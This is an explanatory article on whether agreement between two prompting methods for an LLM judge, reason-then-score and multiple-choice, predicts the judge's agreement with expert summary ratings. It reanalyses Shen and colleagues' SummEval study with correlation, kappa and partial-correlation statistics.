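# Agreement between two LLM evaluation methods as a signal of when human evaluation is needed

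## Why check an automatic judge without asking people?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of another system, such as a summarizer or a chatbot. The prompt contains the output, a description of one quality to rate, such as fluency or factual consistency, and often the source text. The model returns a score, a label or a preference, sometimes with a written reason. Researchers usually check whether those scores match human judgment by paying people to score the same outputs. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) suggested a cheaper approach, in which two automatic methods score one system's outputs and people are brought in only when the two sets of scores diverge. However, the two methods can agree and both be wrong.

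Using language models as judges is now common. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual work, counts 650 papers that mention the practice in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. LLM judges have largely replaced metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. Word overlap works tolerably when there is one right answer, but an abstractive summary, which rephrases the article instead of copying its sentences, can be written well in many ways that share little wording with the reference. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, found that a ROUGE variant tracked human ratings very well for short English answers but was unreliable for free-form text. They also found that GPT-4 was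 a much weaker judge when the prompt contained no reference answer, which is when a judge would be most useful.

### Human scores and what they cost

Human scores serve as the reference because coherence and fluency are qualities readers perceive, and nobody has a way to measure them without readers. Shen and colleagues used human scores from SummEval, a public dataset in which twelve systems summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Shen and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with the average of the three experts' scores.

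That standard has weaknesses too. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point to vague instructions and shifting definitions in human evaluation generally, and show how loosely later work has used SummEval. The original annotators rated five summaries side by side, while studies of LLM judges had the model score summaries singly or in pairs, sometimes on a different scale and with a different definition of fluency. A correlation with SummEval scores therefore shows agreement with one panel's reading of the instructions, which is only partial evidence that a judge measures quality. Those scores are still the best reference most studies have.

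Human scores are also slow to collect. Shen and colleagues estimate that scoring 100 summaries takes a model about 2 minutes and people about 10 hours. At that rate, people would need about 120 hours to score all twelve systems. ChatGPT's fees were about 2 US dollars per system. These figures are from 2023, for a model snapshot that OpenAI has since withdrawn, but people took about 300 times as long, so the estimates could be far off and the model would still be faster.

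Checking an automatic judge against human scores uses up the money it was supposed to save. Anyone who pays experts to score 100 summaries to test a judge already has the scores the judge was meant to supply. The expense makes sense only if the result also holds for outputs that nobody has scored. Shen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's correlation with the experts varied between candidate systems, by up to 0.5 on factual consistency, and between dimensions, so a judge that did well on one summarizer may do badly on a newer one.

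Having people label only a sample reduces the human work but doesn't eliminate it. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models respect research-integrity norms, two LLM judges assessed 21,600 responses and three people independently labelled 1,000 of them. The sample was under 5% of the responses but still required 3,000 human labels. Many teams do far less human checking. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of 49 healthcare studies used no human experts to validate the judge, and that the median among the other 36 was three experts.

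### Correlation and agreement

Two lists of scores can match in several senses, and each common coefficient captures a different one. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the paired scores fall along a straight line. For scores *x* and *y* with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising line, whatever the slope. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures how consistently the two lists order the items, whether the relationship is straight or curved. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Shen and colleagues used tau-b, a variant that adjusts the divisor for ties.

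None of these requires the two scores for an item to be equal. Chance-corrected coefficients do compare the scores themselves. Cohen's kappa is (O − E) / (1 − E), where O is the share of items on which two raters give the same label and E is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart tracings as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so O is 0.85. E is 0.52, which gives a kappa of 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha is similarly defined as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it allows for more than two raters and missing scores. It can also weight disagreements by distance, so that a 1 against a 2 counts less than a 1 against a 4.

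A small invented example shows how far these measures can part. Two judges score five summaries from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The judges rank the summaries identically, ties included, so Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau-b are both 1, and Pearson's is 0.98. But they give the same score to only one summary in five. Chance would produce the same rate of matches, given how often each judge uses each score, so Cohen's kappa is 0. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.05 if the scores are treated as categories and 0.775 if disagreements are weighted by squared distance. A reader who only wants to know which summary is best can use either judge, but the choice matters for deciding whether the average summary deserves a 3, because one judge's average is 3.4 and the other's is 2.6.

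The same thing happens with real judges. Shen and colleagues prompted ChatGPT for a one-sentence reason followed by a score. This prompt gave the best overall match with the experts' preferences between systems, but ChatGPT's average scores were well below the experts' on all four dimensions. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 LLM judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Thirty-six judges had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 of them also passed a test based on kappa, which required a judge to agree with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or better.

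Tied scores are another problem. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Correlation* that if 100 items receive scores from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score, and that statisticians dispute how well rank correlations handle ties. Doostmohammadi and colleagues switched to pairwise accuracy partly for this reason.

Elangovan and colleagues raise a more serious problem with the agreement coefficients, which were designed for human raters, whose errors are largely random and do not recur when the rating is repeated. A model's errors tend to be systematic, and a coefficient built to detect random errors will not detect one that recurs every time. Noisy human labels can hide this difference. On MNLI, a dataset where people judge whether one sentence follows from another, the majority label from Claude 3 Sonnet matched the human majority with an alpha of 0.72, slightly above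 the 0.70 that people reached among themselves. On the 58% of items where every human label was the same, the model's alpha was 0.83. Human agreement on those items is 1.00 by construction, and a model that reproduced the majority view would have come close to that.

### Reliable is not the same as valid

In measurement theory, scores are reliable if they repeat, or if several sets of them are consistent with one another, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable but does not measure the temperature.

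In one study, seven LLM judges assessed whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, before and after small edits, and human annotators determined which edits changed the right answer. When the judges' cut-offs were set so that all of them were stable, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have.

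Agreement between two judges is direct evidence of reliability but only indirect evidence of validity. Inferring validity from agreement would have worked fairly well in SciIntBench. The two judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.942 on about 20,500 responses, and with the human consensus at 0.857 and 0.868 on the audited sample, so their mutual agreement somewhat overstated their agreement with people. The inference would have failed completely in another case. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a multi-agent experiment meant to count the falsehoods its agents asserted. The judge's instructions covered any statement incompatible with the facts, so when an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted it against the agent reporting it. Three capable judges reproduced the error when their labels were scored the same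 way. The error came from the instructions, so better judges would have made it too.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three statistics from educational measurement that need no human labels, only one judge and one prompt. One of them, a standard index of internal consistency, mostly reflected the answers being marked rather than the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short answers against ten-point checklists, the index was 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for error-free marks. In simulation, with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing the mix of answers moved the index anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68.

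Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge needs either correct labels or a deliberate variation of the prompt. The 2023 proposal uses such a variation, since it scores the same outputs under two prompts. By Zhu's account, this can show how much the judge's decisions depend on the wording of its instructions, but labels are needed to measure how often those decisions are correct. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly starts by testing the judge's consistency across prompts, which requires no human scores. A judge that fails can be ruled out at that stage, while one that passes must still be compared with people.

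### Three decisions

Agreement between automatic methods might help people decide which judge to use for a whole task, whether to accept its scores for one candidate system, or whether to accept a single score. Evidence that supports one of these uses does not necessarily support another.

The natural way to test a judge on a whole task is to pool the outputs of many systems. With the reason-then-score prompt, ChatGPT's Spearman correlation with the experts over all 1,200 summaries ranged from 0.285 on fluency to 0.448 on relevance. But pooling mixes easy comparisons with hard ones, and someone choosing between two good summarizers usually faces a hard one. Averaged over the four dimensions, ChatGPT preferred the same system as the experts in 58.5 of 66 pairings, but in only 7 of the 11 pairings where the experts' average scores were closest.

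For one candidate system, the coefficient has to come from that system's outputs alone, which in SummEval are 100 summaries. Shen and colleagues made their proposal at this level. It is more useful to a developer evaluating a new system, but statistically harder because there are fewer outputs and they may differ less in quality.

For a single item, one can compute only the distance between the two scores, not a correlation. In the five-summary example, a rule based on rank correlation would accept all five summaries, while a rule that sent every summary with unequal scores to a human would send four.

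### An earlier version of the idea

Before LLM judges existed, researchers already treated disagreement among automatic scores as a reason to collect human ones. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, compared five summarization metrics, including ROUGE variants, that matched human judgments about equally well on data from 2008 and 2009. Summarizers had improved since then, so Peyrard used a genetic algorithm to generate about 160,000 summaries, from random ones to the highest-scoring it could find. Across all of them, every pair of metrics had a Kendall's tau above 0.6. Among summaries that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.28. At least some of the metrics had to disagree with human judgments in that range. Nobody could tell which, because there were no human scores for summaries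 that good, so Peyrard called for people to label them.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, accepted Peyrard's call for human labels but disputed the explanation for the metrics' disagreement. They divided the scoring range into thirds and found weak agreement in all of them. On the 2008–2009 data, ROUGE-2 and a newer metric, BERTScore, correlated at 0.66 over the full range but at 0.24, 0.38 and 0.33 in the bottom, middle and top thirds. Peyrard had dismissed the width of the range as an explanation because the high-scoring summaries spanned about as much of the scale as the older human-labelled ones, where the metrics still agreed. The comparison by thirds is a cleaner test, and it suggests that metrics disagree whenever the texts are too alike to rank easily. Low agreement may therefore depend more on the summaries than on the metrics.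 Neither study had human scores for the summaries it generated, so neither could test whether metrics that agree are also right.

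## What is the proposed agreement check?

Shen and colleagues had expert scores for every summary they studied, so they could measure how well ChatGPT judged each summarizer. ChatGPT judged some summarizers badly, and the researchers proposed the agreement check to find those cases without human evaluation.

The check takes one candidate system, one dimension and a batch of N outputs.

1. Prompt the LLM judge to write a reason and then a score for each output (reason-then-score, or RTS).
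2. Prompt it again to pick one of five described options for each output, each with its own score (multiple-choice scoring, or MCQ).
3. Correlate the two lists of scores. The result is the agreement indicator, R.
4. If R is above a chosen threshold r, accept the automatic scores. Otherwise, ask people to evaluate the system.

For a system *i* with outputs g(i,1) to g(i,N), the indicator is

R_i = ρ([RTS(g(i,1)), …, RTS(g(i,N))], [MCQ(g(i,1)), …, MCQ(g(i,N))]),

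where ρ is Spearman's, Pearson's or Kendall's coefficient. The threshold r is a cut-off that the user picks and has nothing to do with Pearson's r.

No human score enters this formula. What the user wants to know is the human correlation, P, which has the same form but compares one automatic list with the human scores:

P_i = ρ([LLM(g(i,1)), …, LLM(g(i,N))], [human(g(i,1)), …, human(g(i,N))]).

Each system has one P for RTS and another for MCQ. R is a useful substitute for P only if it tends to be high where P is high, which can be tested only on systems that people have already scored.

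P also depends on which people did the scoring, and in Shen and colleagues' work it measures agreement with one panel of three experts from SummEval. The experts worked in two rounds and could see one another's first scores during the second. Five crowdworkers rated the same summaries, but Shen and colleagues left their scores out because SummEval's creators had found them unreliable. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) scored the SummEval summaries with a newer open model, Qwen2.5-32B. The model's Pearson correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, depending on the dimension, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random.

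Because R is a correlation, two methods can pass the check even when one gives much higher scores than the other. Averaged over the twelve systems, ChatGPT's coherence score was 2.52 with RTS and 3.68 with MCQ, while the experts' average was 3.35. Anyone who accepts the automatic scores still has to choose which method's scores to report.

### The two prompts

Both prompts for factual consistency give ChatGPT the article and the summary, and define consistency as the factual alignment between the two. Shen and colleagues based the definitions on SummEval's wording and added phrases that a language model produced when asked to define the term. They thought a model might apply a definition better if it was partly in the model's own words.

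The RTS prompt requires ChatGPT to write a one-sentence reason and then give a score from one to five, where one means inconsistency and five means perfect consistency. The prompt does not describe scores of two, three or four.

The MCQ prompt replaces the free-form reason with five lettered options. Option A, worth one point, means the summary is totally inconsistent with the article. B means most of the summary is inconsistent, C means some information is consistent and some is not, D means most of it is consistent, and E means all of it is. ChatGPT answers with a single letter.

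There was a good argument for asking for a reason. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that ChatGPT's ratings correlated better with human ratings when it had to explain them. But a free explanation can wander off the dimension. In Shen and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT marked a summary down on consistency for repeating a phrase and leaving out details, and marked another down on fluency for omitting the article's warnings about antibiotics. In a preliminary count on consistency, 42% of ChatGPT's evaluations of one weak system, M11, contained reasoning irrelevant to that dimension, compared with 10% for a strong one, M17. (SummEval identifies its systems by numbers like these.)

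MCQ was meant to prevent this by fixing the acceptable reasons in advance. If ChatGPT takes points off for repetition under RTS but not under MCQ, the two methods will rank the summaries differently and R will fall. Using the two prompts together makes sense because fixing the reasons should prevent at least some of the mistakes that free reasoning leads to.

The argument is plausible but incomplete. Fixed options stop the model from writing down an irrelevant reason, but an irrelevant feature of the summary can still influence which letter it picks. MCQ would then produce the same error as RTS, with no written reason to reveal it.

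Multiple choice also has its own source of bias, because a model may favour options in certain positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open models five-point scales with a description of each score, and rotated the order so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On SummEval data, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that the order of the described scores and their labels can cause bias. Shen and colleagues always listed the options from lowest to highest, so a preference for late options would raise the scores. R would not change if all the scores rose by the same amount.

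The two prompts may also measure slightly different things. The MCQ options differ in how much of the summary is wrong, whereas RTS leaves ChatGPT to decide how serious an error is. A summary with one damaging falsehood among several true statements fits option D, worth four points, but could easily get a two under RTS. This may partly explain why M11 averaged 4.11 on consistency under MCQ and 2.36 under RTS. The experts gave it 3.27.

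Which prompt did better depended on the wording. In an earlier version of the paper, *Are Large Language Models Good Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization?*, Shen and colleagues recommended MCQ. Its Spearman correlation with the experts across all 1,200 summaries was 0.417 on coherence and 0.361 on consistency, compared with 0.305 and 0.313 for RTS. In the version published in December 2023, with reworded prompts, RTS did better.

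Off-dimension scoring may be less of a problem for recent judges, but the evidence is mixed. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judges separated four summary criteria about as sharply as experts did, but grouped the criteria differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve LLM essay judges for halo, the tendency for an overall impression to influence every separate score. On average, the judges showed about as much halo as the human raters who showed the most, but the amount varied widely between judges and depended heavily on how it was calculated.

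### One model scored everything twice

Both lists came from the same model, the gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 snapshot of ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues sent every request separately, so ChatGPT had no access to the score it had given under the other prompt. But the two methods are not fully independent, because the model's training, knowledge and ability to read a news article were the same both times. If it misunderstands an article, it may well do so under both prompts, and this shared error would raise R instead of lowering it.

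Changing the prompt is still a harder test than asking the same question again. The temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary at random, was zero, so repeating the RTS prompt would have produced nearly the same scores. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a small test in which two small open models gave identical scores in three runs for 97% and 92% of responses, but their correlations with human scores were only 0.28 and 0.34.

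### Why ChatGPT's scores needed a check

ChatGPT looked like a good judge when the differences between systems were large, but not on the 11 close pairs. Shen and colleagues chose these by ranking the systems by average human score and comparing only neighbours. ChatGPT with RTS agreed with the experts on 7 of the 11, compared with about 5.5 expected from guessing. On the other 55 pairs, it agreed with them about 94% of the time.

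Other prompts did no better on the close pairs. Two variants that used SummEval's full definitions matched the experts on averages of 6 and 5.25 pairs, and a prompt that asked for one to five stars matched them on 6.75. When ChatGPT saw two summaries side by side, it matched the experts on an average of 6.5 pairs, with 8 on coherence but only 4 on relevance.

Judges based on newer models also had trouble with close comparisons. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, compared automatic rankings of 18 language models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The best automatic rankings had Spearman correlations above 0.9 with the human one. But in one set-up with GPT-4o as the judge, a version of Kendall's tau fell by 25 points when the comparison was limited to models with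 similar ratings. Gao and colleagues had already removed pairs that the human votes could not separate, so indecision among the voters doesn't explain the drop. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes a similar problem in evaluating search systems, where LLM judges did not reliably identify the best systems.

When the summaries all came from one system, ChatGPT's agreement with the experts varied widely. On consistency, P for RTS ranged from −0.086 for M17 to 0.528 for M20, a GPT-2 model not trained for summarization. The gap is 0.51 by Kendall's tau. P also varied between dimensions for the same system, and for M13 it was 0.455 on coherence and 0.063 on fluency. With 100 summaries, a correlation below about 0.2 can't be distinguished from zero at the usual 5% level, so in many of these cases ChatGPT's scores gave no detectable information about which summaries the experts preferred.

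Stronger judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also match people better on some dimensions than on others. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that they did better on qualities that people themselves agreed about, such as completeness and helpfulness.

The pattern that worried Shen and colleagues most was that P tended to fall as the systems improved. To measure this they defined a meta-correlation. The quality of system *i* is its average human score,

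Q_i = (1/N) Σ_j human(g(i,j)),

and the meta-correlation over k systems is

M = ρ([Q_1, …, Q_k], [P_1, …, P_k]).

If a judge works equally well on good and bad systems, M is close to zero. A negative M means that the judge's scores match human scores less closely as the systems get better. For RTS on consistency, M was −0.81 by Spearman's coefficient. The figures for individual systems imply values of about −0.75 on fluency, −0.56 on relevance and −0.04 on coherence. With twelve systems, M needs an absolute value of at least about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the decline is significant on consistency and fluency but not on relevance or coherence.

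M11 and M20, the two least consistent systems, had P values of 0.404 and 0.528 for consistency. For the five systems that the experts rated above 4.9 on average, P was between −0.09 and 0.19.

The experts gave M22 an average of 4.94 out of 5 on consistency, so fewer than 20 of its 100 summaries can have scored below 5. Its P depends almost entirely on how ChatGPT scored those few, which is the narrow-range problem that Bhandari and colleagues found with older metrics. The lower P is therefore not enough to conclude that ChatGPT judges better summaries less accurately. Disagreement among the experts is a less likely cause of it, because they differed least over the most consistent systems. Whatever the cause, ChatGPT's scores don't identify the weaker summaries for someone choosing between two good summarizers.

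The problem remained with GPT-4, which also took points off for reasons unrelated to the dimension. For example, it gave one summary 3 for consistency because the summary omitted the number of people involved in an accident. GPT-4's P values were often higher than ChatGPT's, but on coherence they still ranged from 0.026 to 0.584. On relevance, the meta-correlation is about −0.96, based on the published figures. The narrow range here came mostly from GPT-4's own scoring, since it gave the three best systems averages of 4.95 or higher, while the experts gave them about 4.25.

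In the most extreme case, GPT-4 gave all 100 of M12's summaries a 5 for consistency. A correlation can't be calculated when every score is the same, so P is undefined. R would also be undefined if either prompt gave every summary the same score, and the decision rule would have no value to compare with the threshold. The cautious choice would then be to send the system to human evaluators.

### One system worked through

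The table applies the rule to M8, an older summarizer called Pointer Generator that the experts ranked eighth of the twelve systems overall. It gives Spearman correlations for M8's 100 summaries and the rule's decisions at two possible thresholds.

| Dimension | R | P, RTS | P, MCQ | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.464 | 0.420 | 0.289 | Accept | Ask people |
| Consistency | 0.557 | 0.229 | 0.235 | Accept | Ask people |
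| Fluency | 0.391 | 0.274 | 0.348 | Ask people | Ask people |
| Relevance | 0.517 | 0.519 | 0.349 | Accept | Ask people |

On consistency, the two prompts agreed with each other (R = 0.557) much more than either agreed with the experts (a correlation of 0.229 under RTS and 0.235 under MCQ). A team using a threshold of 0.4 for R would accept the automatic scores and do no human evaluation. The correlations with the experts' scores are probably not zero, but a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the experts' ranking. For most purposes this is a false pass, meaning that the scores pass the check but match human scores poorly.

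The team would not have noticed the problem from the averages either. MCQ gave M8 a mean consistency score of 4.70, almost the same as the experts' 4.65. That might have been good enough for someone who wanted only the system's average, but the individual scores would have been a poor guide to which summaries contained errors.

With a threshold of 0.6, the rule sends M8's consistency to human evaluators, which seems a reasonable use of their time. But the same threshold also rejects the scores on relevance, where P for RTS was 0.519, the second-highest RTS value for any system on any dimension. Raising the threshold avoids the false pass, but it also means collecting human scores where ChatGPT was doing comparatively well.

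The decision at the 0.6 threshold also depends on the correlation coefficient. For consistency, R is 0.613 with Pearson's coefficient, so the same scores that fail with Spearman's narrowly pass. P is still low with Pearson's, at 0.273 for RTS and 0.362 for MCQ. A team therefore has to choose a coefficient before it looks at the results, because otherwise it could pick the one that gives the answer it prefers.

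### A temporary measure

The earlier version of the paper did not include this check. It ended by suggesting that researchers look for ways to combine ChatGPT with human evaluation, and the check was a first attempt at this. Shen and colleagues called it a "temporary efficient framework" and said it did not apply to relevance, because R had no significant relationship with P there for either prompt. They also warned that the right threshold was hard to choose and might differ between datasets. They left better ways of gauging an LLM judge's reliability to future work.

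## Did agreement predict accuracy in the original test?

Agreement predicted accuracy to some extent. When Shen and colleagues tested the check on SummEval, a higher R went with a higher P on factual consistency, with scores from either of ChatGPT's two prompts. On coherence and fluency, this held for only one of the prompts, and on relevance it held for neither. However, the test covered only twelve systems, and a simpler warning sign, the average score ChatGPT gave a system, often predicted P at least as well.

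Shen and colleagues treated each of the twelve systems as one data point and correlated R with P for each dimension and prompt. These are the Spearman correlations, with asterisks marking those they report as significant at the 5% level.

| R compared with | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P for RTS | 0.343 | 0.685* | 0.727* | 0.168 |
| P for MCQ | 0.657* | 0.685* | 0.322 | 0.091 |

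A high value in this table means that systems with the highest R also tended to have the highest P. It doesn't measure how high P was. On consistency, M11 and M12 had almost the same R (0.437 and 0.446), but P for RTS was 0.404 for M11 and 0.087 for M12.

### Twelve data points

Twelve systems are too few to measure the relationship precisely. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.685. R would be nearly useless as a guide to P at the bottom of that range and excellent at the top.

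The failure on relevance is just as uncertain. The interval for the correlation of 0.168 runs from about −0.45 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be as strong as the one estimated for consistency. Shen and colleagues were right not to recommend the check for relevance, but their data don't show that it can't work.

Relevance was a difficult case because R hardly varied, ranging from 0.450 to 0.588 across the twelve systems. With 100 summaries per system, sampling error alone could produce differences of that size. P for RTS varied much more. M8 and M17 had similar R values (0.517 and 0.530), but ChatGPT's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.519 for M8 and 0.204 for M17. ChatGPT was less accurate on M17 even though the two prompts agreed about as much as they did on M8.

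Shen and colleagues also ran eight tests, which increases the odds that at least one would look significant by luck. A strict (Bonferroni) correction for eight tests requires a p-value below 0.00625. None of the Spearman results meets it, although the correlation of 0.727 comes close, with a p-value of about 0.007. But chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in eight tests on average, and Shen and colleagues found four. The tests aren't independent, because they share the same systems and summaries, but luck is unlikely to explain all four results.

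Some of the results depend on which coefficient is used. For RTS on consistency, the correlation falls to 0.506 with Pearson's coefficient and is no longer significant. The correlation for MCQ on coherence is no longer significant with Kendall's tau. RTS on fluency is the most robust result, since it is significant with all three coefficients and its Pearson correlation of 0.797 remains significant after the strict correction.

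The results also depend a good deal on one system, the GPT-2 model M20, which had the highest R on both coherence and consistency. Without M20, correlations recalculated from the published tables fall to 0.59 for RTS on consistency and 0.57 for MCQ on coherence. Neither is significant with the remaining eleven systems. The RTS correlation on fluency stays at 0.69.

Sampling error could have distorted the correlations in either direction. Noise in R and P usually makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is. But R and P for RTS both use the same RTS scores, so a few odd scores can raise or lower both together and make the relationship look stronger. Calculating R on one batch of summaries and P on another would avoid this overlap.

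*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected expert scores for 16 systems from 2017 to 2019, and Shen and colleagues used the 12 abstractive ones. The other four copy whole sentences from the article. Experts gave them average consistency scores between 4.97 and 4.99, so including them would have added little evidence on consistency. They might have helped on coherence, where their averages were lower and more varied.

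### Did good systems simply have similar scores?

The contrast between M11 and M12 suggests that a narrow range of expert scores could also explain the results. The experts gave M11 an average of 3.27 for consistency and M12 an average of 4.96, so M12's scores, like M22's, vary too little to leave more than a hint of a ranking for a judge to match.

Low variation in scores can also lower R. Under MCQ, M17's average consistency score was 4.87 out of 5, so ChatGPT gave at most 13 of its 100 summaries a score below 5, and M17's R was −0.016. If better systems get less varied scores from both ChatGPT and the experts, R and P will fall together even if ChatGPT judges every system equally well.

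Other evaluation studies have found that agreement depends on how different the systems are. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared human and model judgments of several systems that write long answers to questions. People and models agreed less when the comparison included only the best systems, and more when it included only the most dissimilar ones, where people also agreed more with one another. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* warns that adding systems of widely varying quality can raise a judge's correlation with people even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart.

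The published tables allow a rough test of this explanation. A partial correlation estimates how closely R and P are related after removing the part of each that follows Q, the system's average human score. It is

r(RP·Q) = [r(RP) − r(RQ) · r(PQ)] / √[(1 − r(RQ)²)(1 − r(PQ)²)].

For RTS on consistency, the tables give Spearman correlations of 0.685 between R and P, −0.43 between R and Q, and −0.77 between P and Q. (Shen and colleagues report −0.81 for the last of these, but using their figure makes little difference to the partial correlation.) The partial correlation between R and P, controlling for Q, is 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.59 for RTS on fluency, 0.64 for MCQ on consistency and 0.65 for MCQ on coherence.

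All four are close to the original correlations, so differences in average quality explain only a small part of the relationship between R and P. With twelve systems, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant, so these results are borderline. The test is also indirect, because it uses average scores rather than measuring how much the scores vary. Two systems could both average 4 on coherence, one with uniformly decent summaries and the other with a mix of excellent and terrible ones. A better test would use the standard deviation of each system's scores. Shen and colleagues released ChatGPT's outputs, so anyone with the SummEval annotations could run it.

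Even if similar scores fully explained the link between R and P, R would still be useful as a warning that P is low. But it would be a roundabout one, since anybody can see without running a second prompt that ChatGPT has given nearly every summary a 5.

### ChatGPT's average score did about as well

The obvious alternative to R is the average score the judge gives a system, which requires one prompt instead of two and no human scores. The next table shows the Spearman correlation between that average and P across the systems, calculated from Shen and colleagues' published tables. A negative value means that the automatic scores tended to match the experts' scores less closely for systems with higher average scores.

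| Judge and prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, RTS | −0.02 | −0.92 | −0.73 | −0.56 |
| ChatGPT, MCQ | −0.29 | −0.77 | −0.69 | −0.40 |
| GPT-4, RTS | −0.70 | −0.64 | −0.76 | −0.93 |

The sign doesn't matter for prediction, so −0.92 is a stronger relationship than 0.685. In the four cases where R was a significant predictor, the average score was a better predictor than R on consistency with both prompts, equally good on fluency with RTS, and much worse on coherence with MCQ. The average score was also better in three of the four cases where R was not significant, including fluency with MCQ, where the values were −0.69 for the average score and 0.322 for R. In the remaining case, coherence with RTS, neither was very useful.

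The strongest of ChatGPT's results doesn't depend on M20. Without it, the correlation for RTS on consistency is still −0.90.

GPT-4 provides a partial check on the pattern, since its averages predicted P on all four dimensions. The consistency figure leaves out M12, for which P is undefined. The check uses the same summaries and expert scores, so it isn't an independent replication. Shen and colleagues ran GPT-4 only with RTS, so it has no R, and they tested the agreement check on just one judge.

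These results are not enough to conclude that the average is the better indicator. The comparison was made after the results were known, and twelve systems are too few to show which predictor is better. The interval for −0.92 runs from about −0.98 to −0.72, which overlaps with the interval for 0.685 if the sign is ignored.

The average also depends on how generous the judge is. ChatGPT's average fluency scores under RTS ranged from only 1.71 to 3.57, so its scores weren't clustered at the top of the scale. The averages presumably predicted P because they tracked the quality of the systems, and the experts' scores varied less for the better systems. If a judge gave bad systems high scores too, its averages would no longer predict P in this way. A rule that required human evaluation for high averages would also apply to almost every good summarizer. That may be the right decision, but it saves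 no money on the systems that people most want to evaluate.

R may still help predict P beyond what ChatGPT's average score does. With that average held fixed instead of the experts', the partial correlation between R and P is 0.65 for RTS on fluency and 0.63 for MCQ on coherence, both just significant. On consistency, the correlations are 0.58 for RTS and 0.43 for MCQ, and neither is significant. The second prompt therefore seems most worthwhile on coherence, where the average under MCQ was a poor guide to P and R was a reasonable one. On consistency, a single prompt could provide most of the warning about low accuracy.

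### Whose judgment did R predict?

The experts' scores are the standard for all these results. Fabbri and colleagues recruited three experts who had written about summarization, two in papers for academic conferences and one in an undergraduate thesis. They also hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them the same instructions. The crowdworkers had to live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia and have at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%.

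In the first round, the experts' agreement was only 0.41 on a chance-corrected scale, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 after the second round, when they reviewed their largest disagreements. Fabbri and colleagues asked them to stay critical but acknowledged that seeing one another's scores could move their own towards the first-round average. Some of the consensus against which ChatGPT was measured therefore came from the review process.

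Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the experts' and the crowdworkers' average scores. They concluded from examples that the crowdworkers had confused the dimensions. One summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera" but no factual errors. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

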